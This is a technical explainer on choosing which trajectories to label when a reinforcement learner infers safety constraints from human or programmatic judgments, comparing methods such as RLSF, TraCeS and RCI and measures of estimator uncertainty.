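# Choosing which trajectories to label when a reinforcement learner must learn its constraints

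## The problem: learning a safety constraint from a limited number of labels

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits what the program may do. An engineer normally specifies these limits in advance, but sometimes no engineer can. The program can then infer them from a person's judgments of examples of its behaviour. Each judgment takes someone's time, so the choice of examples matters.

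*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) considers a car that has to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or a wild animal. An engineer who wants to discourage lane departures can penalise each second spent outside the lane and set a maximum. But four seconds outside the lane are acceptable when the car is slowly rounding a pothole, but not on a clear road at high speed or in bad weather. The right penalty and the right maximum both depend on the size of the hole, the movements of the animal, the speed and the weather. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) adds that a formula would also have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes. It also points out that a formula that accounts for every neighbouring car and pedestrian, even once written, can need a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. It is easier for a person to watch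 a recording of the whole drive and say whether it was acceptable.

### The decision problem with a constraint

A trajectory, or rollout, is the record of one run: the first state $s_0$ (where the car is, how fast it moves, what surrounds it), the action $a_0$ taken there, the next state $s_1$, and so on. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually with some randomness. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for each step, such as progress towards the destination. The cost $C(s,a)$ is a second number, zero or more, charged for each undesirable step, and the threshold $b$ is the total that is tolerable. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these together:

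$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b$$

$\tau$ is a trajectory, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces, and $t$ is the step number. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The first expression is the objective and the second is the constraint.

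The constraint limits a policy's average cost over its trajectories. With $b=25$ and no discounting, a policy satisfies it even if half of its trajectories have a cost of 5 and the other half have a cost of 45, well over the limit. A label, however, applies to a single trajectory. Low and colleagues address this mismatch by instead requiring that a given share of the policy's trajectories, 90% in most of their experiments, be acceptable.

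Safety rules can be written into the reward as penalties or imposed separately as constraints. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a driving simulator. The car was rewarded for holding a target speed, and the other rules (stay in a lane, keep away from other cars) were added either as a penalty or as a constraint. When the goal was changed to pulling over at the side of the road, the old penalty was so strong that the car did not pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road instead, the penalised car tried to drive between them to keep up its speed. The constrained car pulled over in the first case and stopped in the second, with no retuning. Each scenario needed its own penalty weight, and even the best weight that kept the car within the rules earned less reward than the constraint did. The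 simulator is simple and has a fixed set of controllers, but the result has a general cause, because a penalty fixes how much safety is traded for speed and the right trade-off differs between situations.

Most solvers use a penalty internally and adjust its weight during training. They maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which cost exceeds the threshold, where the weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the solver raises $\lambda$ if the average cost was above the threshold and lowers it, but never below zero, if the average cost was below. The policy can therefore exceed the threshold while $\lambda$ is still settling, and Low and colleagues list unsafe early rollouts among the limitations of their method.

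### When the cost or the threshold is unknown

The CMDP requires both a cost function $C$ and a threshold $b$. In RLSF, Chirra and colleagues fix $b$ in advance but must learn $C$, and they let the cost of each step be either 0 or 1. Learning the constraint then means classifying steps as safe or unsafe, so that the solver can count the unsafe steps and compare the total with $b$.

If the threshold is also unknown, as in TraCeS, each label shows only whether a trajectory's cost is above or below it. Many combinations of cost and threshold then fit the labels equally well, since doubling both leaves every label unchanged. Low and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity contributed to the erratic results of a simple baseline that estimated the two separately. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, remove part of the ambiguity by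 fixing the threshold at zero, so that the learned cost should be positive for an unsafe trajectory and zero or below for a safe one. TraCeS predicts the probability that a trajectory has not yet broken the constraint and derives a cost from that. In each design, a model trained on labels, called the estimator, replaces the part of the constraint that the engineer could not write.

The estimator and the policy train together, in a loop:

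1. Run the current policy and store the trajectories.
2. Choose some of them.
3. Ask the labeller, who may be a person or a program, whether each chosen trajectory (or each part of it) is acceptable.
4. Refit the estimator on all the labels collected so far.
5. Use the estimator to work out the cost of the recent trajectories, and update $\lambda$ and the policy against that estimated cost.
6. Go back to step 1.

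One round of labelling at the start would not be enough, because as the policy improves it reaches states that no labelled trajectory contains, where the estimator's predictions are unreliable. Labelling every trajectory is also impractical. Low and colleagues trained simulated walking robots for ten million steps in episodes of at most a thousand, which makes at least ten thousand trajectories per run. A program with access to the true cost labelled between roughly 2,700 and 5,700 of them, depending on the robot. In a smaller experiment where a person did the labelling instead, the budget was 100 trajectories.

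### Active learning and its baseline

Step 2 is a problem in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The best-known method is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) named in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They trained a classifier on a handful of labelled texts and applied it to all the unlabelled ones. They then obtained labels for the texts whose estimated probability of belonging to the class was closest to 0.5, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process. The baseline is random sampling, which gives every candidate the same chance of being labelled.

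They argue against random sampling because it can miss rare classes. If one text in a thousand belongs to the class and the budget is 500 labels, a random sample has about a 61% chance of containing no member of the class, and nobody can train a classifier on such a sample. In their experiment, on some 319,000 newswire headlines and ten rare topics, fewer than 1,000 selected labels usually did as well as 100,000 or more random ones. In some cases, random sampling took as many as 500 times more labels to do as well.

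That figure overstates the benefit of selection. For six of the ten topics, the classifier did better with 999 selected headlines than with the entire collection, so it was making poor use of large training sets. The advantage also depended on the three examples of the topic that each run started with. When those were unrepresentative, the procedure took many rounds to find more examples of the topic. The gain could be smaller for a reinforcement learner, because violations are often common early in training, and a random sample then includes plenty of trajectories with and without them. The collection of headlines was also fixed, whereas the trajectories available to label change as the policy changes.

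A learner with a constraint can also find a good, acceptable policy without classifying every option, and Lindner and colleagues built their selection rule on this. Their algorithm requests labels only for options that might still be the best acceptable one. It skips any that are almost certainly acceptable, almost certainly unacceptable, or worse than an acceptable option already found. When they added irrelevant dimensions to an artificial problem, their rule needed no more labels than before, while random querying and a rule that reduced uncertainty evenly across all options both needed more.

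### Uncertainty that labels can remove

Selecting trajectories by uncertainty helps only if labelling them reduces that uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds with a pair of examples. Even the best possible model of a coin gives heads and tails even odds before a toss. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means that more data cannot reduce it. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up in a dictionary. This uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from missing knowledge. In driving, an estimator that has never seen a labelled drive on ice has epistemic uncertainty about ice, which more labels can reduce. Its uncertainty about a close pass that half of all passengers would tolerate is aleatoric and would remain however many labels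 it received.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the estimator can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model sees one feature but separate cleanly when it also sees a second. Similarly, labels for lane departures will look partly random to an estimator without weather information, and much less random to one with it. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labels where epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each example where aleatoric uncertainty dominates.

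The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, omits that the data must come from the right place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample with two places, A and B. A single toss of a hidden coin fixes the label at B, while each label at A is a fresh, independent toss. A million labels from A leave the learner exactly as unsure about B as it was at the start, but one label from B removes that uncertainty. Complete separation is an extreme case, but Young shows that near-separation behaves much the same on a finite budget. If one example in a thousand comes from B, a budget far below a thousand labels reduces the uncertainty about B very little on average. Similarly, a policy that never drives on ice will not produce the trajectories from which anyone could learn about ice.

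Choosing trajectories to label involves two decisions, which trajectories enter the candidate pool and which members of the pool get a label. Uncertainty scores and random sampling address only the second, so they cannot select a trajectory that is missing from the pool. The pool usually consists of whatever trajectories the policy produced during its own training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found this in most of the work it reviewed, and suggested research into generating trajectories specifically to make informative queries.

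### Learning a reward and learning a constraint

Much of the evidence on choosing what to label concerns rewards, which researchers commonly learn from preference queries. In a preference query the labeller sees two trajectories, or two segments of trajectories, and says which is better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the same template as the basis of much reward learning for language models, with written answers in place of trajectories. A reward model is then fitted so that its scores predict the choices, normally under the Bradley–Terry model:

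$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat R(\tau_2)-\hat R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to trajectory $\tau$. Only the difference between two totals enters the formula. Add ten to the score of every trajectory and each predicted choice stays as it was, and so does the trajectory that comes out best. For a reward that is harmless.

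Ranking trajectories correctly is not enough to learn a constraint, because a constraint compares a policy's average total cost with a fixed threshold. Suppose a policy produces three equally likely trajectories with true costs of 1, 2 and 30, and an estimator assigns them costs of 1, 2 and 3. The estimated costs rank the trajectories correctly, but their average is 2, while the true average is 11. With a threshold of 5, this unsafe policy would be classified as safe. Li and colleagues argue that this error is typical. One violation tends to lead to others (a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in further trouble soon after), so true costs have a long upper tail. The Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a symmetric distribution and so underestimates the average.

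An accept-or-reject label supplies some of the information that comparisons between trajectories lack. Li and colleagues treat it as a preference query between the labelled trajectory and an imaginary one whose cost equals the threshold. This ties the cost scale to the threshold, but the label still does not indicate how far above the threshold a rejected trajectory's cost is. Some methods learn a reward and a constraint together from preferences, but they need separate preference labels for the task and for safety, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes.

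This difference affects how well results on selecting preference queries carry over to constraint learning. A reward model gains most from pairs whose order is uncertain, and those can lie anywhere on the scale, including among trajectories that are all safe. A constraint estimator learns little from such pairs. It needs labels for trajectories close to the limit, which a selection rule that did well on preference queries may not find.

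## How an estimator learns a constraint from labels on whole trajectories

A label on a trajectory close to the limit helps only if the estimator can determine which steps brought it there, which is the credit assignment problem. When a passenger rejects a drive of 500 steps, the label does not identify the step at fault, but the solver needs a cost for every step.

Learning from labels on whole trajectories has the same form as an older problem, multiple-instance learning, as Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. In multiple-instance learning, a model sees labels only for bags of items and has to infer the label of each item. Here the trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. Under the usual rule, which Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) set out in *SafeMIL*, a bag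 is positive if it contains at least one positive item. If "positive" means unsafe, accepting a trajectory implies that every step was safe, but rejecting it implies only that at least one step was unsafe.

That rule holds only if the labeller tolerates no unsafe steps. With a threshold of 25, an accepted trajectory can contain up to 25 unsafe steps, so the label doesn't show that any particular step is safe. Of the two main methods in this section, RLSF assumes the labeller rejects any trajectory that contains an unsafe step, while TraCeS assumes the labeller rejects a trajectory once its total cost exceeds the limit.

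### Labels on steps, segments, prefixes and whole trajectories

The credit problem disappears if the labeller judges every step. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) has a labeller mark single state–action pairs as safe or unsafe between episodes. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, also work with binary safety feedback and require every step of an episode to be safe with high probability. But a trajectory of 1,000 steps then needs 1,000 judgments. Coarser labels save effort and leave more for the estimator to infer:

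| Label | Question for the labeller | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Is this step safe? | Nothing about that step |
| Segment | Does this stretch contain an unsafe step? | Which of its steps were unsafe |
| Prefix | Has the run broken the constraint by now? | Where the violation happened since the last accepted prefix |
| Whole trajectory | Was the run acceptable? | When it went wrong |
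| Stop signal | At which step should the run have stopped? | Which earlier steps led to the violation |
| Comparison | Which of two segments is safer? | Whether either is acceptable |

Prefix labels narrow down when the first violation occurred because violations in TraCeS are irreversible. If a run is acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the first violation lies between steps 21 and 40. In their simulated walking tasks, Low and colleagues placed a label every 20 steps. One "labelled trajectory" of 1,000 steps can therefore supply 50 training labels, although together they identify only the 20-step block in which the violation occurred. Counts of labelled trajectories are therefore hard to compare across methods, since a labelled trajectory may have only one label in other methods.

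A stop signal locates the violation even more precisely, at least when a program gives it, but people stop a run when they expect trouble. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop in state $s$ as $1-\exp(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)])$, where the sum is the cost the person expects from $s$ onwards. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe a more cautious person, who stops the run earlier. They asked 100 volunteers to watch nine recorded episodes and choose when to stop them, and the stopping times varied between volunteers. An estimator that treats the moment of a human stop as the unsafe step will often label a step before the violation as unsafe.

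Comparisons do not determine where the limit lies, so *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) combines them with accept-or-reject labels on whole trajectories and uses those labels only for calibration. It chooses the trajectories that get these labels uniformly at random, which keeps its statistical test exact.

Theory gives mixed guidance on how much is lost by labelling whole trajectories instead of individual steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study labels that give the total of a trajectory's step values. Their estimator fits a value for each step so that the sums match these totals. They prove that this is harder than learning from step-by-step values by at most a factor polynomial in the trajectory's length. The result requires the labelled data to cover the steps that the new policy will take, and it applies to totals, which contain far more information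 than accept-or-reject labels.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a harsher result for pass-or-fail outcomes. Information about a step shrinks by a factor $\eta$ with every later step that makes a good start harder to tell from a bad one. With $\eta=0.85$, about 4% of the information remains after 20 steps. Evenly spaced checkpoints then give the best worst case if this factor is the same for every step. The loss affects information about earlier decisions that only made a violation more likely, such as entering a bend too fast, but not about an irreversible violation, which fixes the label whatever follows.

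Long trajectories cause a second difficulty if one unsafe step is enough for rejection. If each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, only about one 500-step trajectory in 150 is acceptable. Nearly every label is then a rejection, and the estimator has very few accepted trajectories to compare with the rejected ones.

### RLSF: every step takes the label of its segment

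In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the labeller watches a whole trajectory, then labels contiguous segments of $k$ steps, marking a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to label more consistently this way than by counting unsafe steps or judging the segment overall without a set rule.

A neural network estimates $p(s,a)$, the probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all of its steps are, so its probability $P$ of being safe is a product:

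$$P=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t)$$

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood. Each segment labelled safe adds $-\log P$ to the loss, and each segment labelled unsafe adds $-\log(1-P)$. The second term lowers the log-probability of each step in the segment, with a gradient of size $P/(1-P)$ that can be close to zero or very large. If 500 steps each have $p=0.9$, then $P$ is about $10^{-23}$ and the gradient is practically zero. The model already predicts the unsafe label by giving every step a small probability of being unsafe, so the loss gives it almost no incentive to identify the step responsible. If safe segments have instead pushed each $p$ up to 0.99999, then $P$ is 0.995 and the gradient for each of the 500 steps is about 200. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss on trajectory-level labels, the gradients were large at first and then quickly vanished or exploded.

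They replaced the unstable term. The expression $1-\prod p$ is the probability that at least one step is unsafe, and in its place they put $\prod(1-p)$, the probability that every step is unsafe. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per step:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\ \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\ \sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Each step now takes the label of its segment, and the task becomes ordinary classification of single steps, with wrong labels on some of the safe ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that this surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss, so a low value of the first guarantees a low value of the second. The two can still be very far apart. An ideal estimator that marks the one unsafe step in a rejected segment and clears the other 499 has a likelihood loss of zero, while its surrogate loss is infinite.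 Minimising the surrogate therefore leads to a different answer:

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

$n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the number of times the step occurs in segments labeled safe and unsafe, respectively. RLSF assigns the step a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a labeller has judged twenty driving segments of ten steps each. Each of the ten accepted segments contains nine steps of cruising and one of braking. Each of the ten rejected segments contains one step of following another car too closely, four of braking to restore the gap, and five of cruising.

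| Kind of step | Occurrences in accepted segments | Occurrences in rejected segments | $p^*$ | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 90 | 50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Following too closely | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Braking is harmless and is the right response to the danger here, but the estimator assigns it a cost because it occurs mostly in rejected segments. As a result, the estimated cost is 5 instead of 1 for a rejected segment and 1 instead of 0 for an accepted one.

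The estimate also depends on how many segments of each kind the labeller saw. With 50 rejected segments instead of 10, cruising would occur 90 times in accepted segments and 250 times in rejected ones. Its $p^*$ would fall to 0.26, and every kind of step would count as unsafe, even though all the labels would still be correct. A rule that mostly selects violating trajectories can therefore raise the estimated cost of ordinary behaviour.

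RLSF can misclassify only safe steps, because a truly unsafe step never occurs in an accepted segment. The unsafe step's $n_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore zero, and RLSF always assigns it a cost. Chirra and colleagues conclude that a policy whose estimated cost is within the threshold also has a true cost within it. Their proof assumes that the labels include every step the policy might take and that the labeller never accepts a segment with an unsafe step. The second assumption fails if the labeller tolerates some cost. Low and colleagues report that they labelled trajectories for RLSF by the rule they used for TraCeS, accepting a run until its cost reached 25, so the guarantee does not cover RLSF's results in their comparison.

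Shorter segments reduce the overestimate, and single-step labels remove it. Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF in 14 environments but used one label per episode in only seven, all with a threshold of zero, so their results are limited evidence about whole-trajectory labels. In the other seven they used a label for every step. Four of those contained small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly, and in one of the four, longer segments led to a much larger overestimate and a marked drop in performance. The other three were driving scenarios, the case that motivated labelling whole drives, but an untrained driver was so unsafe there that a labeller would have rejected every long segment. In the most demanding environment, a program labelled about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or almost eight million steps.

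Overestimation makes the policy too cautious. In a task where a simulated car circles inside two boundaries, RLSF kept violations to about 0.5% of steps but earned an average reward of 9.4, against 14.3 for the best run with the true cost. Raising the threshold by a constant recovered some of the reward, but the guarantee holds only if that constant is no larger than the overestimate, which is unknown in advance. The error can also persist, because a policy that avoids a harmless step never produces the labels that would show the step is harmless.

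SafeMIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, learns a cost for each step from rejected trajectories and a large unlabelled collection. It fits the costs so that a bag of rejected trajectories has a higher average total cost than a bag of unlabelled ones. A large bag dilutes the effect of harmless stretches cut from rejected runs. But SafeMIL relies on the same kind of contrast as RLSF, so a harmless step that usually accompanies violations can still be assigned a cost.

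### TraCeS: the chance that nothing has gone wrong yet

TraCeS also multiplies one factor per step, but each factor depends on everything that has happened so far. Low and colleagues begin from irreversibility, the assumption that no later action can undo a violation. The probability that a run is still acceptable can then only stay level or fall as the run continues. The estimator predicts how much of that probability survives each step:

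$$\hat P_t^{\Delta}=\frac{\hat P(\text{no violation by step }t)}{\hat P(\text{no violation by step }t-1)},\qquad \hat P(\text{no violation in }\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat P_t^{\Delta}$$

A change factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a factor near 0 means that the probability that the trajectory is safe dropped sharply. A small recurrent network processes the trajectory in order and keeps a running summary of it, so the factor can depend on earlier steps. This matters when the constraint tolerates some unsafe steps. With a limit of 25, the first few unsafe steps should barely change the probability, but an identical step that takes the total past 25 should bring it close to zero. RLSF has to give both steps the same cost if the state and action are the same.

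For each step, the network outputs two numbers, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, which define a log-normal distribution (the logarithms of its values follow a bell curve). TraCeS draws a value $U_t=\exp(\mu_t+\sigma_t\epsilon)$ from it, where $\epsilon$ is a standard normal random number, and sets the factor to $e^{-U_t}$. Since $U_t$ is positive, the factor always lies between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is $\exp(\mu_t+\sigma_t^2/2)$, and $\sigma_t$ controls its relative spread. TraCeS also uses this spread to compute the score for choosing trajectories to label.

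Consider a car that drifts over a lane marking and returns, in four steps:

| Step | Event | Drawn $U_t$ | Change factor $e^{-U_t}$ | Probability of no violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving in lane | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | Drifting towards the marking | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.942 |
| 3 | Crossing it at speed | 1.20 | 0.301 | 0.284 |
| 4 | Back in lane | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.278 |

For step 3, the parameters might be $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.4$, which give a mean of about 1.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.50. Another draw could easily be 0.74, with a factor of 0.48, or 1.65, with a factor of 0.19. Step 4 has a factor close to 1 even though the run has probably failed by then, because returning to the lane adds no new evidence.

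Training uses binary cross-entropy, the likelihood loss that RLSF abandoned. If the labeller rejects the four-step run, the loss is $-\log(1-0.278)=0.33$, and if the labeller accepts it, the loss is $-\log 0.278=1.28$. A rejection pushes all four values of $U_t$ up with the same gradient magnitude, $0.278/0.722\approx 0.39$, so this label alone cannot single out step 3. The estimator has to learn that from accepted runs that contain steps like 1, 2 and 4 but none like 3. A prefix label can provide this contrast within the same run. If the labeller also accepts the first two steps as a prefix, that label pushes $U_1$ and $U_2$ down with a gradient magnitude of 1, so the two labels together lower $U_1$ and $U_2$ and raise $U_3$ and $U_4$.

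The force can vanish here too, as it did in RLSF. Low and colleagues bound each $U_t$ at 7, so no single step can cut the probability by more than a factor of about 1,100. A thousand such steps could still bring the product practically to zero, so the short prefixes probably also contribute to the stability. When each run had only one label, at its end, average cost exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks they tried.

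The benchmarks provide the true cost of each step, so the learned costs could be checked against it. The learned costs were below average on steps with no true cost and above average on the few steps around the point where the total passed 25. Low and colleagues therefore describe them as signals for controlling the policy and do not claim to recover the true cost. Because the learned costs depend on earlier steps, TraCeS passes the network's running summary to the policy and to the part of the solver that predicts future cost.

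### From a probability to a constraint

A constrained solver needs costs that add up and a threshold for their average, while TraCeS has probabilities that multiply. Low and colleagues start from the requirement that a share $d$ of the policy's trajectories be acceptable, and replace the unknown labels with the estimator's predictions $\hat p_\tau$, the product of the change factors. Taking logarithms gives $\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau]\ge\log d$. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so a stricter condition is enough:

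$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde C_t\Big]\le \tilde b,\qquad \tilde C_t=-\log\hat P_t^{\Delta}=U_t,\qquad \tilde b=-\log d$$

This has the standard form, so any solver for constrained problems can use it. For $d=0.9$, the surrogate threshold $\tilde b$ is 0.105. The four-step run above has a surrogate cost of 1.28, so a policy that produced only such runs would far exceed the threshold.

The stricter condition can reject policies that meet the original requirement. Suppose a policy produces ten equally likely trajectories, nine with a predicted probability of 0.99 and one with 0.2. The average probability is 0.911, which satisfies $d=0.9$, but the average surrogate cost is 0.17, above the limit of 0.105. The gap widens as the estimator becomes more confident. If each bad trajectory has a predicted probability of 0.001 and the good ones have zero surrogate cost, at most about 1.5% of a policy's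 trajectories can be bad, so a nominal requirement of 90% good trajectories becomes about 98.5%.

Low and colleagues prove that the gap is at most $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_\tau)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest probability that the estimator can assign. On long trajectories $\epsilon$ is so small that the bound is too large to be numerically useful, as they acknowledge. The effect of $d$ in their experiments was in the expected direction. Changing $d$ between 0.8 and 0.99 made little difference, while lowering it to 0.5 raised the average cost above the limit on all four tasks tested. They report average true cost rather than the share of acceptable trajectories, so their tables do not show directly whether a policy achieved the required share.

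This caution protects only against averaging errors. If the estimator assigns a high probability to runs that a person would reject, the policy satisfies the surrogate constraint while breaking the real one. RLSF's tendency to overestimate cost comes instead from how it spreads labels over steps, and it holds only for steps in the labelled data.

### Stop signals and differences between predictions

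Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI) uses a fixed set of recorded trajectories and no further labels during training. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) cut each unsafe trajectory at its first unsafe transition and give it a total cost of 1, and each safe trajectory a total of 0. They then train a recurrent network to predict the total and apply it to every prefix. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction when that step is added. They also adjust the last step's cost so that the step costs sum to the label.

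If the predictions after four steps of an unsafe run are 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.90, the costs of the first three steps are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.55. The fourth step costs 0.20 plus a correction of 0.10, which brings the total to exactly 1. Gelo and colleagues prove that redistributing cost within trajectories in this way leaves the set of acceptable policies and the best policy unchanged, however inaccurate the network is. This would hold even for a network that put the entire cost on the first step, so the theorem doesn't show that the cost falls on the steps that made the run unsafe. The theorem also assumes undiscounted sums, and a solver that discounts later steps would give a cost more weight once RCI had moved it earlier.

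The solver receives costs before the final step, so it can learn more easily which situations are dangerous. In simulated highway driving, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic, while the cost from the original stop labels stayed near zero until the end. Gelo and colleagues report roughly a fivefold reduction in violations across highway driving and a robot-arm task. They found no significant loss of reward on the highway, although a test on so few training runs could miss a moderate loss. They caution that the costs reflect statistical association and can identify a risky situation without identifying the action that caused it.

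Early and colleagues had tried estimating each step's value as the difference between successive predictions, using trajectories with numeric labels, but the values were often poor. They suspected this was because training never computes the step values and so cannot correct them. They instead used a network that outputs a value for each step and trained it to make the sum of those values match the label. TraCeS follows this second design, in that its loss acts directly on the step credits.

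### What each method has to know in advance

TraCeS does not need the threshold that RLSF uses. It needs the share $d$ instead, which is easier to choose because it does not depend on the units of an unknown cost. In their main experiments, Low and colleagues also trained the estimator on an existing labelled dataset before the policy began to learn, and the label counts they report cover only later retraining. TraCeS still stayed within the limit on the four tasks where they tested it without this pretraining.

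In return for the extra knowledge it requires, RLSF learns a cost function that is separate from the threshold, so an engineer can change the threshold or reuse the function elsewhere. Chirra and colleagues learned costs with a simple point-shaped robot and used them, without new labels, to train a four-legged one. On the harder of two tasks, the four-legged robot stayed within the threshold and earned a reward of 1.20, compared with 1.45 when trained with the true cost. In TraCeS, the labels themselves depend on the threshold, so when Low and colleagues doubled it to 50, they had to generate new labels.

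Low and colleagues' simple baseline, which learns the cost and the threshold separately, predicts that the labeller will accept a trajectory with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat C(\tau)-\hat b\big)}$$

where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost and $\hat b$ the learned threshold. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference matters. A total of 3 with a threshold of 5 gives a probability of 0.88, and so does a total of 103 with a threshold of 105. No number of labels on whole trajectories of equal length can decide between the two, so the model is not identified.

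This ambiguity doesn't affect the policy if the solver uses undiscounted totals, because adding 100 to every total and to the threshold leaves the comparison between them unchanged. But if the extra 100 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps and the solver discounts by 0.99 per step, the discounted total rises by only about 10 while the threshold rises by 100. The constraint then becomes far too loose. Prefix labels would reveal this particular shift, because an equal amount per step adds less to a short prefix than to a long one.

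With 6,000 labelled trajectories, the baseline's average cost was about 100 on one walking task and 284 on another, both far above the limit of 25. TraCeS stayed within the limit on both tasks with about half as many labelled trajectories. The baseline's formula matches how the simulator produced the labels, by comparing a sum of step costs with a threshold, so the problem was in fitting the model, not in its form. Low and colleagues suspected that the ambiguity contributed but did not test this.

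## Measures of the estimator's uncertainty

Selection by uncertainty needs a number for each candidate trajectory that shows how unsure the estimator is about its label. Researchers have proposed several such scores. They respond to different things, so a trajectory at the top of one ranking can be at the bottom of another. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that a trajectory violates the constraint. (TraCeS predicts the probability that it does not, which is $1-p$.)

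### The entropy of a single prediction

The simplest score depends only on $p$. It is the entropy of the predicted label, in bits:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when $p=0.5$, and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Labelling the candidates with the highest entropy therefore means labelling those with $p$ closest to 0.5, which is the uncertainty sampling of Lewis and Gale. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the solver already runs the estimator on every recent trajectory.

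Entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For a close pass that half of all passengers would tolerate, it stays at 1 bit even as labels accumulate. Entropy is also unreliable when the predicted probability is wrong, and Chirra and colleagues point out that neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Events they give a 90% probability may happen much more or less often than that.

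If an estimator makes a prediction for each step, the uncertainties of the steps must also be combined into a score for the trajectory. When Chirra and colleagues compared selection rules, they averaged the entropy of the step predictions along the trajectory. In a trajectory with 499 steps that are certainly safe and one that has a 0.5 probability of being safe, the doubtful step decides whether the labeller accepts the trajectory, but the average entropy is only 0.002 bits. A trajectory in which every step has a 0.9 probability of being safe scores 0.47 bits, over 200 times as much. Averaging is a poor fit for a constraint that a single step can break, because it favours mild doubt at every step over serious doubt at one.

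### Disagreement among several estimators

Epistemic uncertainty exists where different estimators could fit the same labels equally well but make different predictions. One way to measure it is to train several estimators and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method for rewards. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers trained several reward predictors, each on a sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. They then drew many unlabelled pairs, used each predictor to forecast which clip the person would prefer, and requested labels for the pairs on which the forecasts varied most.

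The same rule works for a constraint if each of $K$ estimators predicts a violation probability $p_k$ for a single trajectory. With $\bar p$ as their average, the score is

$$V=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

Resampling makes this variance depend on the amount of data. Each resample omits about 37% of the labels. When hundreds of similar trajectories have the same label, omitting some of them barely changes the prediction. But when the prediction depends on a single label, only some of the estimators are trained on it, so their predictions are likely to differ.

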